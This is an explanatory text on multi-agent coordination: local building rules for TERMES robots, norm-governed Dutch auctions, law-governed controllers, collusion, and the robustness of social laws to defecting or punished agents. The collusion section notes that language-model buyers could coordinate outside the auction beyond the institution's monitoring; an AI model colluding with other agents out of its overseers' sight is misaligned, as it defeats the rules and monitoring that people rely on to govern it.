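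No robot needs to know how many others there are, so a new one can join in by loading the program and the map. The 2011 paper estimates how much adding robots speeds up building a structure of *N* bricks when fetching each brick takes time *L*. A single robot needs time proportional to something between *N*(√*N* + *L*) and *N*(*N* + *L*), depending on the shape. With *N* robots that never get in each other's way, the time is proportional to *N* + *L*. Real robots get in each other's way because they share one entrance and one brick supply, so a robot on the ground that has waited too long leaves and comes back after a random interval.

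Petersen notes that a robot stuck on top of the structure can block those behind it. On a single path this halts all the work, but on a branching structure the others may still be able to build elsewhere. The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* says that a robot that breaks or has to leave doesn't affect the others, which is true if it stops away from the structure.

Working independently slows the robots mainly towards the end of a job. Petersen simulated structures with paths that branch and rejoin, and compared independent robots with robots that a central controller always sends to a site that needs a brick. With 341 bricks, the independent robots finished half the structure in about twice the optimal time. After about 60 per cent of the structure was built, they fell much further behind, because robots choosing branches at random seldom found the last empty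 sites. On a single path, the controller had no advantage. Deng and colleagues later found that adjusting the probabilities at the branches could shorten construction by a factor of about 100 in some examples.

### Three real robots

In one simulation, 20 robots built a tower. The physical system had three robots and 48 foam bricks. In the longest test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours, at about 20 minutes per staircase. It picked up a brick in all 36 attempts and attached one in 27 of 30. Werfel and colleagues corrected minor errors by hand, and six times they had to return the robot to the ground and reset it. The causes included dust on a sensor and a fall from the structure. Petersen counts seven such errors in the same test, including a badly placed brick.

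Three robots added the last four bricks to a castle-like structure in 23 minutes and built an eight-brick trident in 31 minutes, both without errors. In the trident run, however, each robot had its own branch to complete, so the simulations are stronger evidence than this run that robots can divide the work without anyone assigning it.

These structures are small because errors accumulate. Petersen calculates that a straight eight-brick staircase takes 116 actions. If each action succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 31 per cent of the time. The robots can correct many small errors, such as poor alignment on a brick, but their rules include no way to fix a misplaced brick. However, Werfel and colleagues showed that people can add or remove bricks during construction without disturbing the robots, as long as the rules could have produced the result.

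### A designer who knows the whole program

Luo and colleagues consider a designer who doesn't know the agents' internals. Local rules can be just as useful to a designer who does. In TERMES, Werfel and colleagues know the target structure, the sensors and the robots' full program. They use local rules because each robot can sense only its immediate surroundings, and because a system without a central controller keeps working as robots come and go.

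The test for placing a brick is a state-based rule, which depends on where the robot is, what it is carrying and how high the nearby stacks are. The designers could write this rule without knowing how many robots would take part, how fast they would work or which would break down.

They did need to know that all the robots would run the same program. If an added robot put bricks anywhere, a single brick could create a gap that no robot could fill, and the other robots could no longer make reliable inferences about distant sites. More robots can therefore be added to TERMES, provided they follow its rules.

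### Deriving rules for other structures

TERMES bricks sit directly on top of one another, so the seams between them run straight up through the structure. Bricklayers avoid this by laying each brick across two below it. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Robotic Assembly of Reusable Rectangular Blocks*, derive local rules for building overlapping walls from blocks that cover two cells.

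Their compiler generates the possible layouts of blocks for a given shape and ranks them. It prefers those with the fewest seams through four layers, then those with the fewest through three, and so on. The robots receive a map with arrows, as in TERMES, and a test for placing blocks that takes in cells up to three away. For one test structure, the compiler's ranking gave these results:

| Layout | Seams through four layers | Seams through three layers | Seams through two layers |
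|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Median | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| Worst | 33 | 2 | 2 |

In simulated shaking tests, towers with optimised overlaps withstood considerably more disturbance before collapsing. The robots don't have to assess the wall's strength, because the compiler already accounts for it in the layout. The hardware evidence is more limited. Huang and colleagues demonstrate a single prototype building a two-layer, L-shaped staircase.

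*Pinch-Free Orientations of Polyomino Grid Graphs* (Fox and Damian, 2026) studies how fast a computer can derive a safe building order from the target shape. It considers only flat shapes. Each block must connect to the existing structure, and no block may go between two others in a line.

Suppose robots are building a ring of eight blocks around a hole, starting in the middle of the left side. If they extend the ring in both directions at the same speed, the two ends meet in the middle of the right side, where a robot can't insert the last block because there is already one above and one below. The algorithm by Fox and Damian builds the shape column by column and grows each column from one block. If the right-hand column starts at the bottom, robots place its top corner last. That corner has neighbours only to the left and below, so a robot can still insert the block.

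This provably works for every connected flat shape, including shapes with holes. If the list of cells is already sorted, doubling the number of cells doubles the computing time, whereas the bound for an earlier method quadruples. The proof assumes that robots can reach any empty cell, even one enclosed by blocks. Robots that have to drive along the ground could be unable to reach the last cells, even though the order of placement is correct.

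## An auction governed only through its messages

The designers of TERMES wrote the program that decides where each robot puts its brick. An online auction has no such designer, because each buyer brings its own software agent and keeps that agent's program private. An *electronic institution* is a software environment in which such agents can act only by sending messages. It specifies which messages they may exchange and in what order. *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies* (García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues) adds obligations, permissions and prohibitions to such an institution and describes the programs that apply them.

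An institution divides its business into *scenes*, such as registration, trading and payment, each with its own protocol. The rules address agents by role, such as buyer or seller. Each outside agent communicates through a *governor*, a program that the institution supplies to make sure the agent follows the protocol. When the protocol allows several messages or leaves a value open, the outside agent chooses which to use.

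A protocol alone is often too permissive. For example, it may let agents leave the auction room at any point, even if they still owe money. The norms prohibit only the agents that owe money from leaving.

### The rules of a Dutch auction

García-Camino and colleagues also specified a Dutch auction for electronic institutions. In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody bids. The rules cover five situations:

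1. *Price call.* The auctioneer offers the goods at a price, and every buyer then has permission to bid at that price. If nobody bids, the auctioneer must call a lower price, unless it has reached the minimum at which the seller will part with the goods.
2. *Permitted bid.* A buyer's message is at first only an attempt. The institution records it as a bid if the buyer has permission to send it.
3. *Simultaneous bids.* If several buyers bid at the same call, nobody gets the goods and the auctioneer must start again at a higher price.
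4. *Unsupported bid.* If the only bidder has too little credit to pay, there is no sale. The buyer pays a fine, and the auctioneer again starts at a higher price.
5. *Sale.* If the only bidder has enough credit, it gets the goods and must pay the price it bid.

In plain form, the rule for the sale is:

> If the auctioneer has called price *p*, only buyer *b* has bid at that call, and *b*'s credit is at least *p*, then add the obligation that *b* pay *p*.

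García-Camino and colleagues give a similar rule for an ordinary purchase. When a seller offers an item at a price and a buyer later replies that it will buy at that price, the buyer becomes obliged to pay. In their example, an agent that agrees to buy a car for 1,200 must then pay in the payment scene and may not ask to leave that scene.

A designer has to consider how the rules interact. Suppose one rule turns every permitted attempt into a bid, and another fines every prohibited attempt. If all buyers have permission to bid but the institution has banned one of them, both rules apply to that buyer's attempt, so the buyer pays the fine and the bid still counts. García-Camino and colleagues avoid this with a rule that accepts an attempt only if it is permitted and not prohibited.

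### Eight price calls

Suppose three buyers want a crate of fish. Buyer A has a credit of 50, B has 20 and C has 40. The auctioneer starts at 30, lowers the price by 2 when nobody bids, and restarts 4 above the last call when a bid fails. The minimum price is 10. The fine is 10 per cent of credit, the figure García-Camino and colleagues use in a sample rule for prohibited messages.

| Call | Price | Bids | Result |
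|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | None | Price falls |
| 2 | 28 | B | Credit too low; B pays a fine of 2; restart at 32 |
| 3 | 32 | None | Price falls |
| 4 | 30 | None | Price falls |
| 5 | 28 | None | Price falls |
| 6 | 26 | A and C | No sale; restart at 30 |
| 7 | 30 | None | Price falls |
| 8 | 28 | C | C gets the fish and must pay 28 |

After the tie, C decided to bid one step earlier, while A kept waiting for 26. If C had also kept waiting, they would have tied in every later round and the auction would never have ended. Two equally urgent trains get stuck in the same way if no rule breaks the tie. The auctioneer could prevent this by drawing lots after a certain number of ties.

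The fine also has a weakness, because B loses only a tenth of its remaining credit each time and so never runs out. After ten unsupported bids it would still have about 7 of its original 20, and it would have forced ten restarts. A fixed fine, or expulsion after a few offences, would stop this.

Alternatively, the institution can regiment the rule. García-Camino and colleagues describe a "draconian" governor that removes prohibited messages from its agent's options before the agent chooses. With such a governor, B could not have bid 28. If the other buyers had behaved as before, the fish would have gone to C at the fifth call instead of the eighth.

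### What the institution can observe

An institutional rule can refer only to facts that the institution has on record: the messages that agents have attempted or sent, their obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and items such as credit, prices and the time. It cannot refer to agents' beliefs or intentions. For example, the rule "a buyer must bid once the price is below what the goods are worth to it" would never apply, because the institution has no record of what the goods are worth to anyone. If it asked the buyers, it could not check their answers.

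The designer also has little reason to ask how an agent makes its decisions. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that a system cannot prescribe how the independent parties sharing it make decisions, and he has no interest in regulating private behaviour that doesn't affect others. An institution that leaves such behaviour alone can admit any agent that can send the right messages, whether a simple script or a person at a keyboard.

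A rule can respond to an agent's silence only after that silence has been recorded as an event. In García-Camino and colleagues' design, a governor can wait for a set time and then record that its agent failed to answer. This matters in a Dutch auction because most buyers say nothing at most calls, and the auctioneer has to know when to lower the price.

Buyers can still decide what the fish is worth to them and when to bid. Suppose it is worth 35 to C. C would gain 5 by bidding at 30, or 7 by waiting for 28 if nobody else bids first or at the same time. Leaving restarts aside, waiting is better if C thinks its chance of winning at 28 is more than 5 in 7, or about 71 per cent. C may calculate this, copy what it did last week or guess.

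The rules therefore guarantee that each crate goes to at most one buyer, at a price the auctioneer has called and the buyer's recorded credit can cover. But the buyer who values a crate most may not get it. If the fish was worth 40 to A, for example, A still lost it by waiting for the price to reach 26.

### A bid is an action

In the auction, the messages are the actions that the rules govern, whereas the tunnel's rule governs the trains' movements and uses their messages only as input. C's bid, for example, changes what C owes.

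In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues describe such effects as changes in the normative relationships between agents, and also give the example of a bidder who becomes committed to paying. This happens because the institution treats a certain message as a bid when an agent in a certain role sends it in a certain scene, whereas the same words in a private chat would not commit the agent to paying.

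This also changes what a dishonest agent can do. Under the basic tunnel rule, an agent can exaggerate its urgency without penalty. C's bid of 28 is neither true nor false, because it isn't a claim about what the fish is worth to C, and C has to pay for it. Other auction messages, such as a seller's description of the goods, are claims.

### A controller beside each agent

Applying the rule on simultaneous bids requires seeing every buyer's bids, so García-Camino and colleagues use a shared store of facts. The governors write messages to it, and at regular intervals a single *institutional agent* applies the rules and writes the next state. The governors must wait while it does this.

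Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, distribute this work. Each agent in a group sends and receives the group's messages through its own *controller*, a trusted program. All controllers apply the same law, and each keeps a record about its agent that the agent cannot alter. When a message leaves or arrives, the controller applies the law using only that event and that record, and may forward, change or block the message or update the record. Minsky and Ungureanu assume nothing about the agents except that they send and receive messages.

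Their main example is a database that many clients share. A client needs one unit of budget for each query. A regulator hands out the budgets, and clients may pass units on to each other. Suppose the regulator gives client X five units, and X wants to give two of them to client Y:

1. X sends its controller a request to move two units to Y.
2. The controller checks that X has at least two units and reduces X's budget to three.
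3. It replaces the request with a message that grants two units, and sends this to Y's controller.
4. Y's controller adds two units to Y's budget and informs Y.

X can now send three queries, and its controller will block a fourth. Transfers between clients never increase the total budget, even though no central office has to keep accounts. If a grant cannot be forwarded, an additional rule restores the sender's budget.

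The law can also take effect when an agent does nothing. In one version, a client that sends no query for ten seconds loses its remaining budget to the regulator. Minsky and Ungureanu call this an enforced obligation because the controller itself imposes the penalty when the deadline passes. A controller could enforce payment in an auction the same way if it held the buyer's money.

Nobody has to join the group, but if the database accepts only queries sent under the law, anyone who wants to use it has to comply. To make sure sender and receiver are under the same law, each controller attaches a hash, a short code computed from the text of its law, to its messages. The receiving controller accepts a message only if the hash matches that of its own law.

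### Local controllers or a central institution

Minsky and Ungureanu compare their controllers with a central coordinator that every message must pass through. If the coordinator takes 2 milliseconds per message, it becomes congested above 500 messages a second, and one overactive agent can slow down all the others. With *n* agents, each with its own controller, the limit is 500*n* messages a second if the traffic is evenly spread.

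They also estimate how much longer a message takes to reach a distant agent than it would without any regulation:

| Arrangement | Additional time |
|---|---|
| Controllers on the agents' own machines | About 2% |
| Central coordinator without congestion | About 100% |
| Separate controllers on distant, trusted machines | About 200% |

A central coordinator doubles the time because each message makes two long trips instead of one. The 2 per cent figure is based on a controller taking 1 millisecond to apply the law. The controllers Minsky and Ungureanu built took about 3.5 milliseconds, which would raise the figure to about 7 per cent.

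The last row of the table matters most for an auction because an agent could tamper with a controller on its own machine, and a buyer could do so to raise its own credit. Moving the controllers to trusted machines makes tampering harder, but each message must make three long trips, so the system is slower than one with an uncongested coordinator. Two agents that share a trusted controller save one of these trips.

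Local control works best for rules that concern one agent at a time. Buyer B's controller can block a bid that exceeds B's credit, but it cannot detect a tie between A and C because it sees neither bid. The auctioneer's controller can, since all bids arrive there. Minsky and Ungureanu show that their system can enforce any policy a central coordinator can, by having the law send the relevant messages to one agent. Everybody then depends on that agent as a central point for those messages, although the buyers' controllers can limit how many reach it.

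In an electronic institution, the rule for ties is easier to write because the shared state contains every bid, but the auction stops if the institutional agent stops. A Dutch auction needs someone to call the prices anyway, so relying on a central agent is less of a drawback for it than for a database with thousands of independent clients.

### Collusion between buyers

Suppose A, B and C agree by telephone that A and B will stay silent and that C will share the savings with them. C can then wait until the price falls to 10 instead of paying 28. The rules permit every message sent in the auction, and A and B have only kept quiet, as buyers with no interest in fish would.

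The designer can add a rule against such agreements, but the telephone call creates no event in the institution for the rule to apply to. Noriega and colleagues explain that prohibitions are generally harder to monitor than obligations. An agent that has fulfilled an obligation often has an interest in showing it, as a buyer does by producing a receipt. Nobody has a similar interest in publicising a breach of a prohibition, so the monitoring has to be pervasive.

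The institution can still look for signs of collusion. If the same three buyers take turns winning at the minimum price for months, or regularly pay each other through the institution's own payment scene, an investigator has a reason to question them. Such a pattern isn't proof, since demand may be low. Evidence from outside the institution, such as a confession by one of the buyers, could justify a fine. A higher minimum price limits the damage even if nobody detects the agreement. These difficulties remain when the buyers are language models, which may also be able to communicate outside the auction.

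### Harm outside the messages

C may pay for the fish and receive a crate that was left in the sun. The auction can block a bid that exceeds a buyer's recorded credit, but it cannot make a seller keep fish cold. Noriega and colleagues point out that a designer can regiment only what is inside the system. A bank, for example, can prevent overdrafts but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains.

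*Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) describes a later design in which controllers also regulate the messages between a system's components and their environment. The law then covers more of what the agents do, but only actions that take the form of messages.

Singh discusses what can be done about the rest, using the example of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, in which researchers share marine instruments and data. A borrower may change an instrument's built-in software against the terms of the loan, and a partner in a joint experiment may publish the results on an outside website. The system cannot prevent either, because it controls neither the instrument nor the website. But those affected may find out later and complain. The initiative can then require the person responsible to replace the instrument or retract the publication, or it can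 cancel their account.

Sanctions after the event also leave room for judgement. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a dangerous algal bloom. The initiative imposes no sanction, because the disclosure protected public health. A filter that could block the message would have had to detect the emergency at the moment of sending to let the message through.

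### False content in a permitted message

If a seller describes three-day-old fish as "caught this morning", the governor cannot detect the false claim, because the institution has no record of when the fish was caught. The governor can check that the sender is a seller and that the protocol allows a description at this point. It can also compare a claim with the institution's own records, for instance when a buyer says it has already paid through the institution.

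Someone therefore has to examine the fish. The institution can employ an inspector, or withhold the seller's payment until the buyer has opened the crate. If the description was false, sanctions can serve the two purposes that Noriega and colleagues distinguish. A refund compensates the buyer, and a fine or a ban discourages the seller from trying again. Buyers can also lie, by complaining about good fish to get their money back, so the institution needs a way to settle disputes.

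All these sanctions require the institution to know whom it is dealing with. Noriega and colleagues point out that giving every participant an account is trivial, but establishing who is behind it in the physical world is much harder. If a banned seller can open another account the same afternoon, it loses little more than the time it takes to register.

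## Agents that no rule constrains

A banned seller who opens a second account and three buyers who collude by telephone both escape the auction's rules, but in different ways. The ban applies to the seller, who breaks it, whereas the telephone call takes place where the institution has no rules. Agents that do as they please may look alike from outside. Yet there are four possible reasons why no rule holds them back, and each calls for a different remedy:

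| Reason | Example at the tunnel | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids nothing | Both trains may enter at any time | Write a law |
| The rule is silent in this state | The rule settles who enters first, but not what a train does afterwards | Complete the rule or add a default |
| The agent is outside the law's reach | Another company's maintenance vehicle uses the tunnel | Extend the law, or influence the agent through others |
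| The agent disobeys | A train that has to wait enters anyway | Block or sanction the violation, or choose a law that survives it or that nobody gains by breaking |

The wrong remedy can be useless or harmful. A new law won't stop a driver who ignored the old one, and the owner of the maintenance vehicle may never have agreed to pay fines. Fining a train for what it did in a situation its rule didn't cover is a sanction without a reason, and Grossi and colleagues warn that such sanctions weaken the power of norms to motivate agents.

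*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) uses a model that makes the four cases easy to separate. Each transition belongs to the one agent that causes it, and a law is a set of forbidden transitions. The vacuous law is the empty set. A law doesn't constrain an agent in a given state if the set contains none of the agent's transitions from that state, and it doesn't constrain the agent at all if the set contains none of the agent's transitions from any state. A disobedient agent takes a forbidden transition.

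A model of partial compliance leaves out the forbidden transitions of the agents who comply and keeps all the transitions of the others. If nobody complies, nothing is removed, so the model is the same as under the vacuous law, which forbids nothing. An observer therefore can't tell from the agents' behavior whether they have no law or one that they all ignore.

### When the rule is silent

Luo and colleagues rule out silence by definition, since *γ*ₐ must always return an available action.

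The paper's own train example doesn't quite meet this requirement. In *q*₁, where train 2 has already passed, train 1 has a rule but train 2 has none, and in *q*₂ the reverse is true. In *q*₃ both trains have passed and neither has a rule. The gap is easy to fill if a train that has passed can only drive on, since the function then has just one action to return. But such a rule restricts the train no more than having no rule would, so the definition gives every agent an instruction without always constraining it.

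An agent also doesn't need to communicate to have an instruction. In another of their examples, two agents consult nobody, and each has to perform the same action, *α*, to bring about a result that neither can guarantee alone. The claim by Luo and colleagues that an agent that doesn't communicate doesn't know what to do is true only of rules that depend on reports.

Rules that people write for real systems will have gaps, like the missing case for a train that reports "medium" urgency. What happens then depends on the default:

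| Default | Both trains at their entrances | One train already in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Anything is permitted | Both may enter and crash | It may drive out or stay |
| Do nothing | Both wait indefinitely | It blocks the tunnel |
| Ask | One enters if somebody answers | It blocks the tunnel until somebody answers |

When a law consists of prohibitions, anything it doesn't prohibit is usually permitted. In the model of Ågotnes and colleagues, every transition that the law doesn't list is legal. This default is dangerous at the tunnel, because the law omits a case in which the trains need a rule.

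Having no rule about an action also differs from explicitly permitting it. Grossi and colleagues retell an example by Bulygin in which a king, Rex, appoints a minister who can make laws but can't alter the king's. If Rex has permitted hunting on Saturdays and the minister then bans it all week, the ban has no effect on Saturdays. If Rex had said nothing about Saturdays, the ban would presumably have covered them too. A designer can therefore leave out a rule so that a local operator can add one later, but should write down an explicit permission to protect the agents' freedom.

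"Do nothing" prevents the crash but leaves the trains stuck, since their reports don't change while they wait. In *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz let a law mark a condition that an agent should wait for before acting. They note that this makes sense only if the agent can sense the condition and doesn't have to bring it about itself. A train waiting for the tunnel to clear meets both requirements. A train that waits because its rule has no case for "medium" will wait forever, because nothing on the track will supply the missing instruction. Stopping can also cause a crash, as on the single loop of Traffic Law 1, where a robot that stops gets hit from behind.

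"Ask" works only if somebody can answer. If the trains ask each other, they exchange the same reports that the rule couldn't handle. A signaller could choose between the trains and would have little to do, since they would call only when their rule had a gap. The trains would still need to know what to do until the answer came. Waiting is sensible at the entrances, but a train already in the tunnel should drive out. A good default therefore depends on the state, so writing one amounts to completing the rule.

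### One train without a rule

Now suppose that the rule has no gaps but binds only train 1. Train 1 compares the two reported urgencies and does as the rule requires, while train 2 does whatever it likes:

| Train 1's instruction | Train 2 goes | Train 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Crash | Train 1 passes first |
| Wait | Train 2 passes first | Neither moves |

Train 2 can prevent a safe passage by doing the same thing train 1 is instructed to do, whatever that is. Luo and colleagues express this by saying that the ATL-Γ formula ⟨1⟩*ψ* is false in *q*₀, where *ψ* means that both trains eventually pass.

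A better rule for train 1 wouldn't help, because train 1 has no successful strategy. It can avoid a crash by always waiting in *q*₀, but then it gets through only if train 2 goes first. The designer has to change what train 2 does or what the tunnel allows. A barrier that admits one train at a time would prevent the crash even if the designer doesn't know how train 2 makes its decisions.

### A law that survives one defector but not two

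With more agents, a law may still work if a few of them ignore it. Ågotnes and colleagues list several reasons an agent might not comply. It may never hear of the rule because a message got lost. It may decide that breaking the rule is in its interest, or it may be a computer virus that acts against any reasonable interest. Good incentives help only with agents that respond to them. Penalties require somebody to detect the violation and reach the violator, which can be hard across national borders. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore ask how much disobedience there can be before a law stops working.

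In their example, four agents at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. They take turns to act, and they need the following equipment:

| Agent | Printer (1) | Scanner (2) | PC (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | | Yes |
| b | Yes | Yes | |
| c | | Yes | Yes |
| d | | Yes | |

All the agents follow some basic rules, such as never holding two items of the same kind or an item they don't need. The law adds that an agent that holds everything it needs must give it all up on its next turn. The goal is for every agent to repeatedly hold everything it needs at once.

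With all four agents present, the law works only if a and b both comply, because if either keeps the printer, the other can never print. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore call the coalition {a, b} *necessary*. It isn't *sufficient*, because c and d could each keep a scanner and leave b without one. The law works if a and b comply and at least one of c and d does too.

After agent a leaves, the remaining agents no longer compete for the printer, but b, c and d all need one of the two scanners. If one of them keeps a scanner for good, the other two can take turns with the second. If two of them each keep one, the third never gets a scanner. The law now tolerates any one defector but not two. Ågotnes and colleagues define a law's *resilience* as the largest number of defectors it can tolerate, whichever agents they are, so its resilience has risen from 0 to 1.

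If instead all four agents needed only a PC, the resilience would be 2, because it would take three defectors to occupy all three PCs. The designer could also make the original system more robust by adding a second printer, without changing the law or the agents. Then a and b would no longer compete, and the law would still work with any one defector, even with all four agents present.

These figures are for defectors that break only the rule about giving up equipment. A defector that also ignored the ban on holding two items of the same kind could take both scanners, and the resilience would be 0 again. Counting defectors is also of little use to the designer if they are likely to fail together. For example, if c and d run the same program, one bug can turn both into defectors.

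Checking whether a coalition is sufficient is easy if the objective has to hold on every run of the system. It is enough to test the case where only the coalition's members comply, because runs are only removed when more agents comply. For example, to show that a law for 20 agents still achieves its objective when any two defect, one only has to test the 190 possible pairs of defectors.

The shortcut fails for objectives that require something to remain possible. Suppose the designer wants to leave open the possibility that b never gets its equipment. The law achieves this if only b complies, because a can then keep the printer, but not if a and c also comply. For objectives in general, checking sufficiency is co-NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a given set of defectors defeats the law, but no known method can always quickly show that no such set exists.

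### Whom the designer relies on

A guarantee is meaningful only with a *compliance assumption*, which states who will obey. Ågotnes and colleagues include this assumption in a logical formula, [*P*]*φ*, which is true if *φ* holds whenever the set of complying agents has the property *P*. After agent *a* has left the conference, the law's objective holds under the assumption "at least two agents comply" but not under "at least one agent complies".

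An assumption may also concern what agents want. Karpas and colleagues call a law robust to *rational* agents if all agents reach their goals when each follows a plan that would work if that agent were alone. A law is robust to *adversarial* agents if each agent reaches its goal even when the others obey the law but otherwise do all they can to stop it.

In a model where only one train moves at a time, a tunnel law can require a train to wait until the tunnel is free. This works among rational trains, because a train that enters also has an incentive to leave. But the law doesn't forbid staying in the tunnel, so an adversarial train can enter and stay, and the other train waits forever.

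Karpas and colleagues test a law by having a planning program search for plans that work for each agent separately but end in a deadlock or a failed action when the agents carry them out in some order. If none exist, the law is robust to rational agents. The same program can test for adversaries by treating all agents but one as a single opponent whose goal is already met, so the opponent can use its moves to obstruct the remaining agent.

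The approaches differ in what they assume about obedience and about everything else:

| Guarantee | Who obeys | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shoham and Tennenholtz's useful laws | Everyone | Others choose any legal action |
| Rational robustness in Karpas and colleagues | Everyone | Others' plans get in the way |
| Adversarial robustness in Karpas and colleagues | Everyone | Others obstruct within the law |
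| ⟨*A*⟩*ψ* in Luo and colleagues | The members of *A* | All others may do anything |
| Resilience *k* in Ågotnes and colleagues | All but any *k* agents | The *k* agents may break the law |

A designer may know which agents are reliable, for instance because they all belong to one company. Ågotnes and colleagues ask whether any law achieves the objective when only those agents are certain to comply. Answering this question is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably harder than finding a law that everybody obeys. The law may still include rules for the unreliable agents, because the result could be better if some of them comply.

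### Agents that punish

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) studies systems in which the designer controls some agents and uses them to influence the rest. In one example, robots from several designers share a warehouse, and a law requires them to return every tool to its place. A new designer builds a robot that saves time by not returning tools. The original designer can't reprogram that robot but still controls a number of others.

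Brafman and Tennenholtz model the encounters as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. In each round, chance picks two agents to play. An agent's payoffs are:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −10 |
| Agent defects | 10 | −5 |

The law requires everyone to cooperate, which gives each agent a payoff of 2 per encounter. An agent that defects against a law-abiding one gets 10, and its victim loses 10. The law makes this exploitation easier because the defector can predict what its victim will do.

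The designer therefore programs some of the controlled agents to defect against any agent that has broken the law. Against such a *punishing agent*, a deviator can get at most −5. Compared with obeying the law, it gains 8 when it meets an ordinary law-abiding agent and loses 7 when it meets a punishing one. If *x* is the share of punishing agents among those it may meet, deviation doesn't pay when

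10(1 − *x*) − 5*x* < 2,

which means that *x* must be greater than 8/15, or about 53 per cent. A lone deviator among 100 other agents is deterred only if at least 54 of them punish. This is a large share, and it is necessary because the punishment is mild compared with the temptation. If a punishing agent could push a deviator's payoff down to −70, slightly more than one in ten would be enough.

The same reasoning works for other two-player games. To find the harshest punishment, Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the encounter as a game in which the punishing agent aims only to keep the other's payoff low. They then compare the deviator's payoff under this punishment, its best payoff against a law-abiding agent, and the payoff from obeying, averaged over the two roles in the game.

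The choice of law also affects how many punishing agents the designer needs. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 0 instead of 2. The total payoff is then the same whether both agents cooperate or one cooperates and the other defects. The law could require both to cooperate, or it could assign cooperation to one role and defection to the other. Since chance assigns the roles, each agent averages 0 under either law. More than two thirds of the other agents have to punish under the first law, but slightly more than one third is enough under the second, because only the agent in the cooperating role can gain by breaking it.

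If the threat works, the punishing agents never have to carry it out. But the threat must be credible and known in advance, so Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the punishment is hard-wired and common knowledge. The punishing agents must also observe encounters or hear about their results. A deviator that can take on a new identity, like the banned seller, escapes punishment. The calculation also assumes that deviators act alone and maximise their expected payoff.

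In the example, an agent that breaks the law by accident has little reason to return to it, because the punishing agents defect "from now on". Grossi and colleagues similarly argue that if sanctions are too high, nothing is left to deter an agent from further violations once it has violated the norm.

### Agents that teach

Brafman and Tennenholtz also consider an agent that doesn't know the game and learns from its payoffs. A threat has no effect on such an agent until it has been carried out. In their setup, the designer controls one agent, the teacher, and tries to make the other, the student, cooperate. This part of their work includes simulations, while their results on punishing agents are purely theoretical.

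In the simulated prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 10 if both cooperate and −6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 13 and the other gets −13. The simulations used two kinds of student. A "blind" student keeps one running value for each action, based on the payoffs that immediately followed it. A student with memory also considers the previous round and values future payoffs.

One simple way to teach is tit for tat, in which the teacher copies the student's previous action. This gave disappointing results with blind students. When such a student defects, the teacher defects in the next round, and the student attributes the bad payoff to its own action in that round. If it has returned to cooperating by then, it learns to avoid cooperating.

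Students that had memory cooperated almost all the time with a tit-for-tat teacher, provided they kept experimenting through a high fixed level of randomness in their choices. When the randomness declined during the run, a teacher that was itself a learner identical to the student did better than tit for tat.

A rough calculation shows why memory matters. Suppose student and teacher are at first equally likely to cooperate or defect. For each action, Brafman and Tennenholtz add up the two possible payoffs in the current round and the two in the next, with the next round counting for 0.9 as much:

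- Cooperate: (10 − 13) + 0.9 × (10 + 13) = 17.7
- Defect: (13 − 6) + 0.9 × (−13 − 6) = −10.1

The difference of 27.8 favours cooperation. If the student ignored the next round, the figures would be −3 and 7, and defection would look better. In simulations with various payoffs and weights, most students cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time when the difference was above 8, and almost all cooperated less than 20 per cent of the time when it was below 0.

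For blind students, Brafman and Tennenholtz computed a nearly optimal teaching policy that was very successful. But the teacher has to know the internal values the student currently assigns to its actions. The computation covered about 40,000 student states and took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. For the simplest student with memory, it would have had to cover about 10¹⁸ states. Tit for tat requires only the student's last action, so a designer can use it with an agent whose program is private.

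Influencing another agent can also mean knowing when to stop teaching it. In another simulation, two agents push a block for 10,000 rounds, and each prefers that the other push hard. Two learners without a teacher made 7,618 hard pushes in total. A teacher that always pushes gently can train the student to push hard, but the total can't exceed 10,000 because only the student pushes hard. Brafman and Tennenholtz got much better results when the teacher pushed gently only until the student had formed the habit, and then pushed hard too.

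### Laws that agents have no reason to break

Punishment would be unnecessary if obeying were already the best choice. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) looks for laws that make it so in encounters between two agents that judge each action by its worst outcome. His example is a contractor whose pay depends on how many goals it can guarantee to a client. A law limits each agent to certain actions. It is *stable* if, when the other agent obeys, no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than the allowed ones do, and if all the allowed actions guarantee it the same payoff.

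One might expect the most precise law to be the most stable, but Tennenholtz proves that a looser one can succeed where every convention fails. In his illustration, two agents can each invest in A, B, C or D. The following payoffs for agent 2 fit his description:

| Agent 2 chooses | Agent 1 chooses A | Agent 1 chooses B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
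| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the law requires agent 1 to choose A, agent 2 knows this and can get 2 by choosing D. If the law requires agent 1 to choose B, agent 2 can get 2 by choosing C. But if the law only forbids C and D, agent 1 is free to choose A or B, and agent 2 doesn't know which it will choose. Agent 2 then obeys the law, because A and B guarantee 1, while either C or D might get it nothing.

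The result also holds for agents that minimise regret, the difference between what they got and the most they could have got. Agent 2's regret is at most 1 if it chooses A or B, but can reach 2 if it chooses C or D. The result is more fragile for agents that maximise their expected payoff. Agent 2 then does better with D as soon as it thinks agent 1 is more likely to choose A than B. If a wrong guess gave it a payoff of -5 instead of 0, it would have to be more than 6/7 certain that agent 1 would choose A. A law of this kind therefore works best when agents don't develop predictable habits and a wrong guess leads to a large loss.

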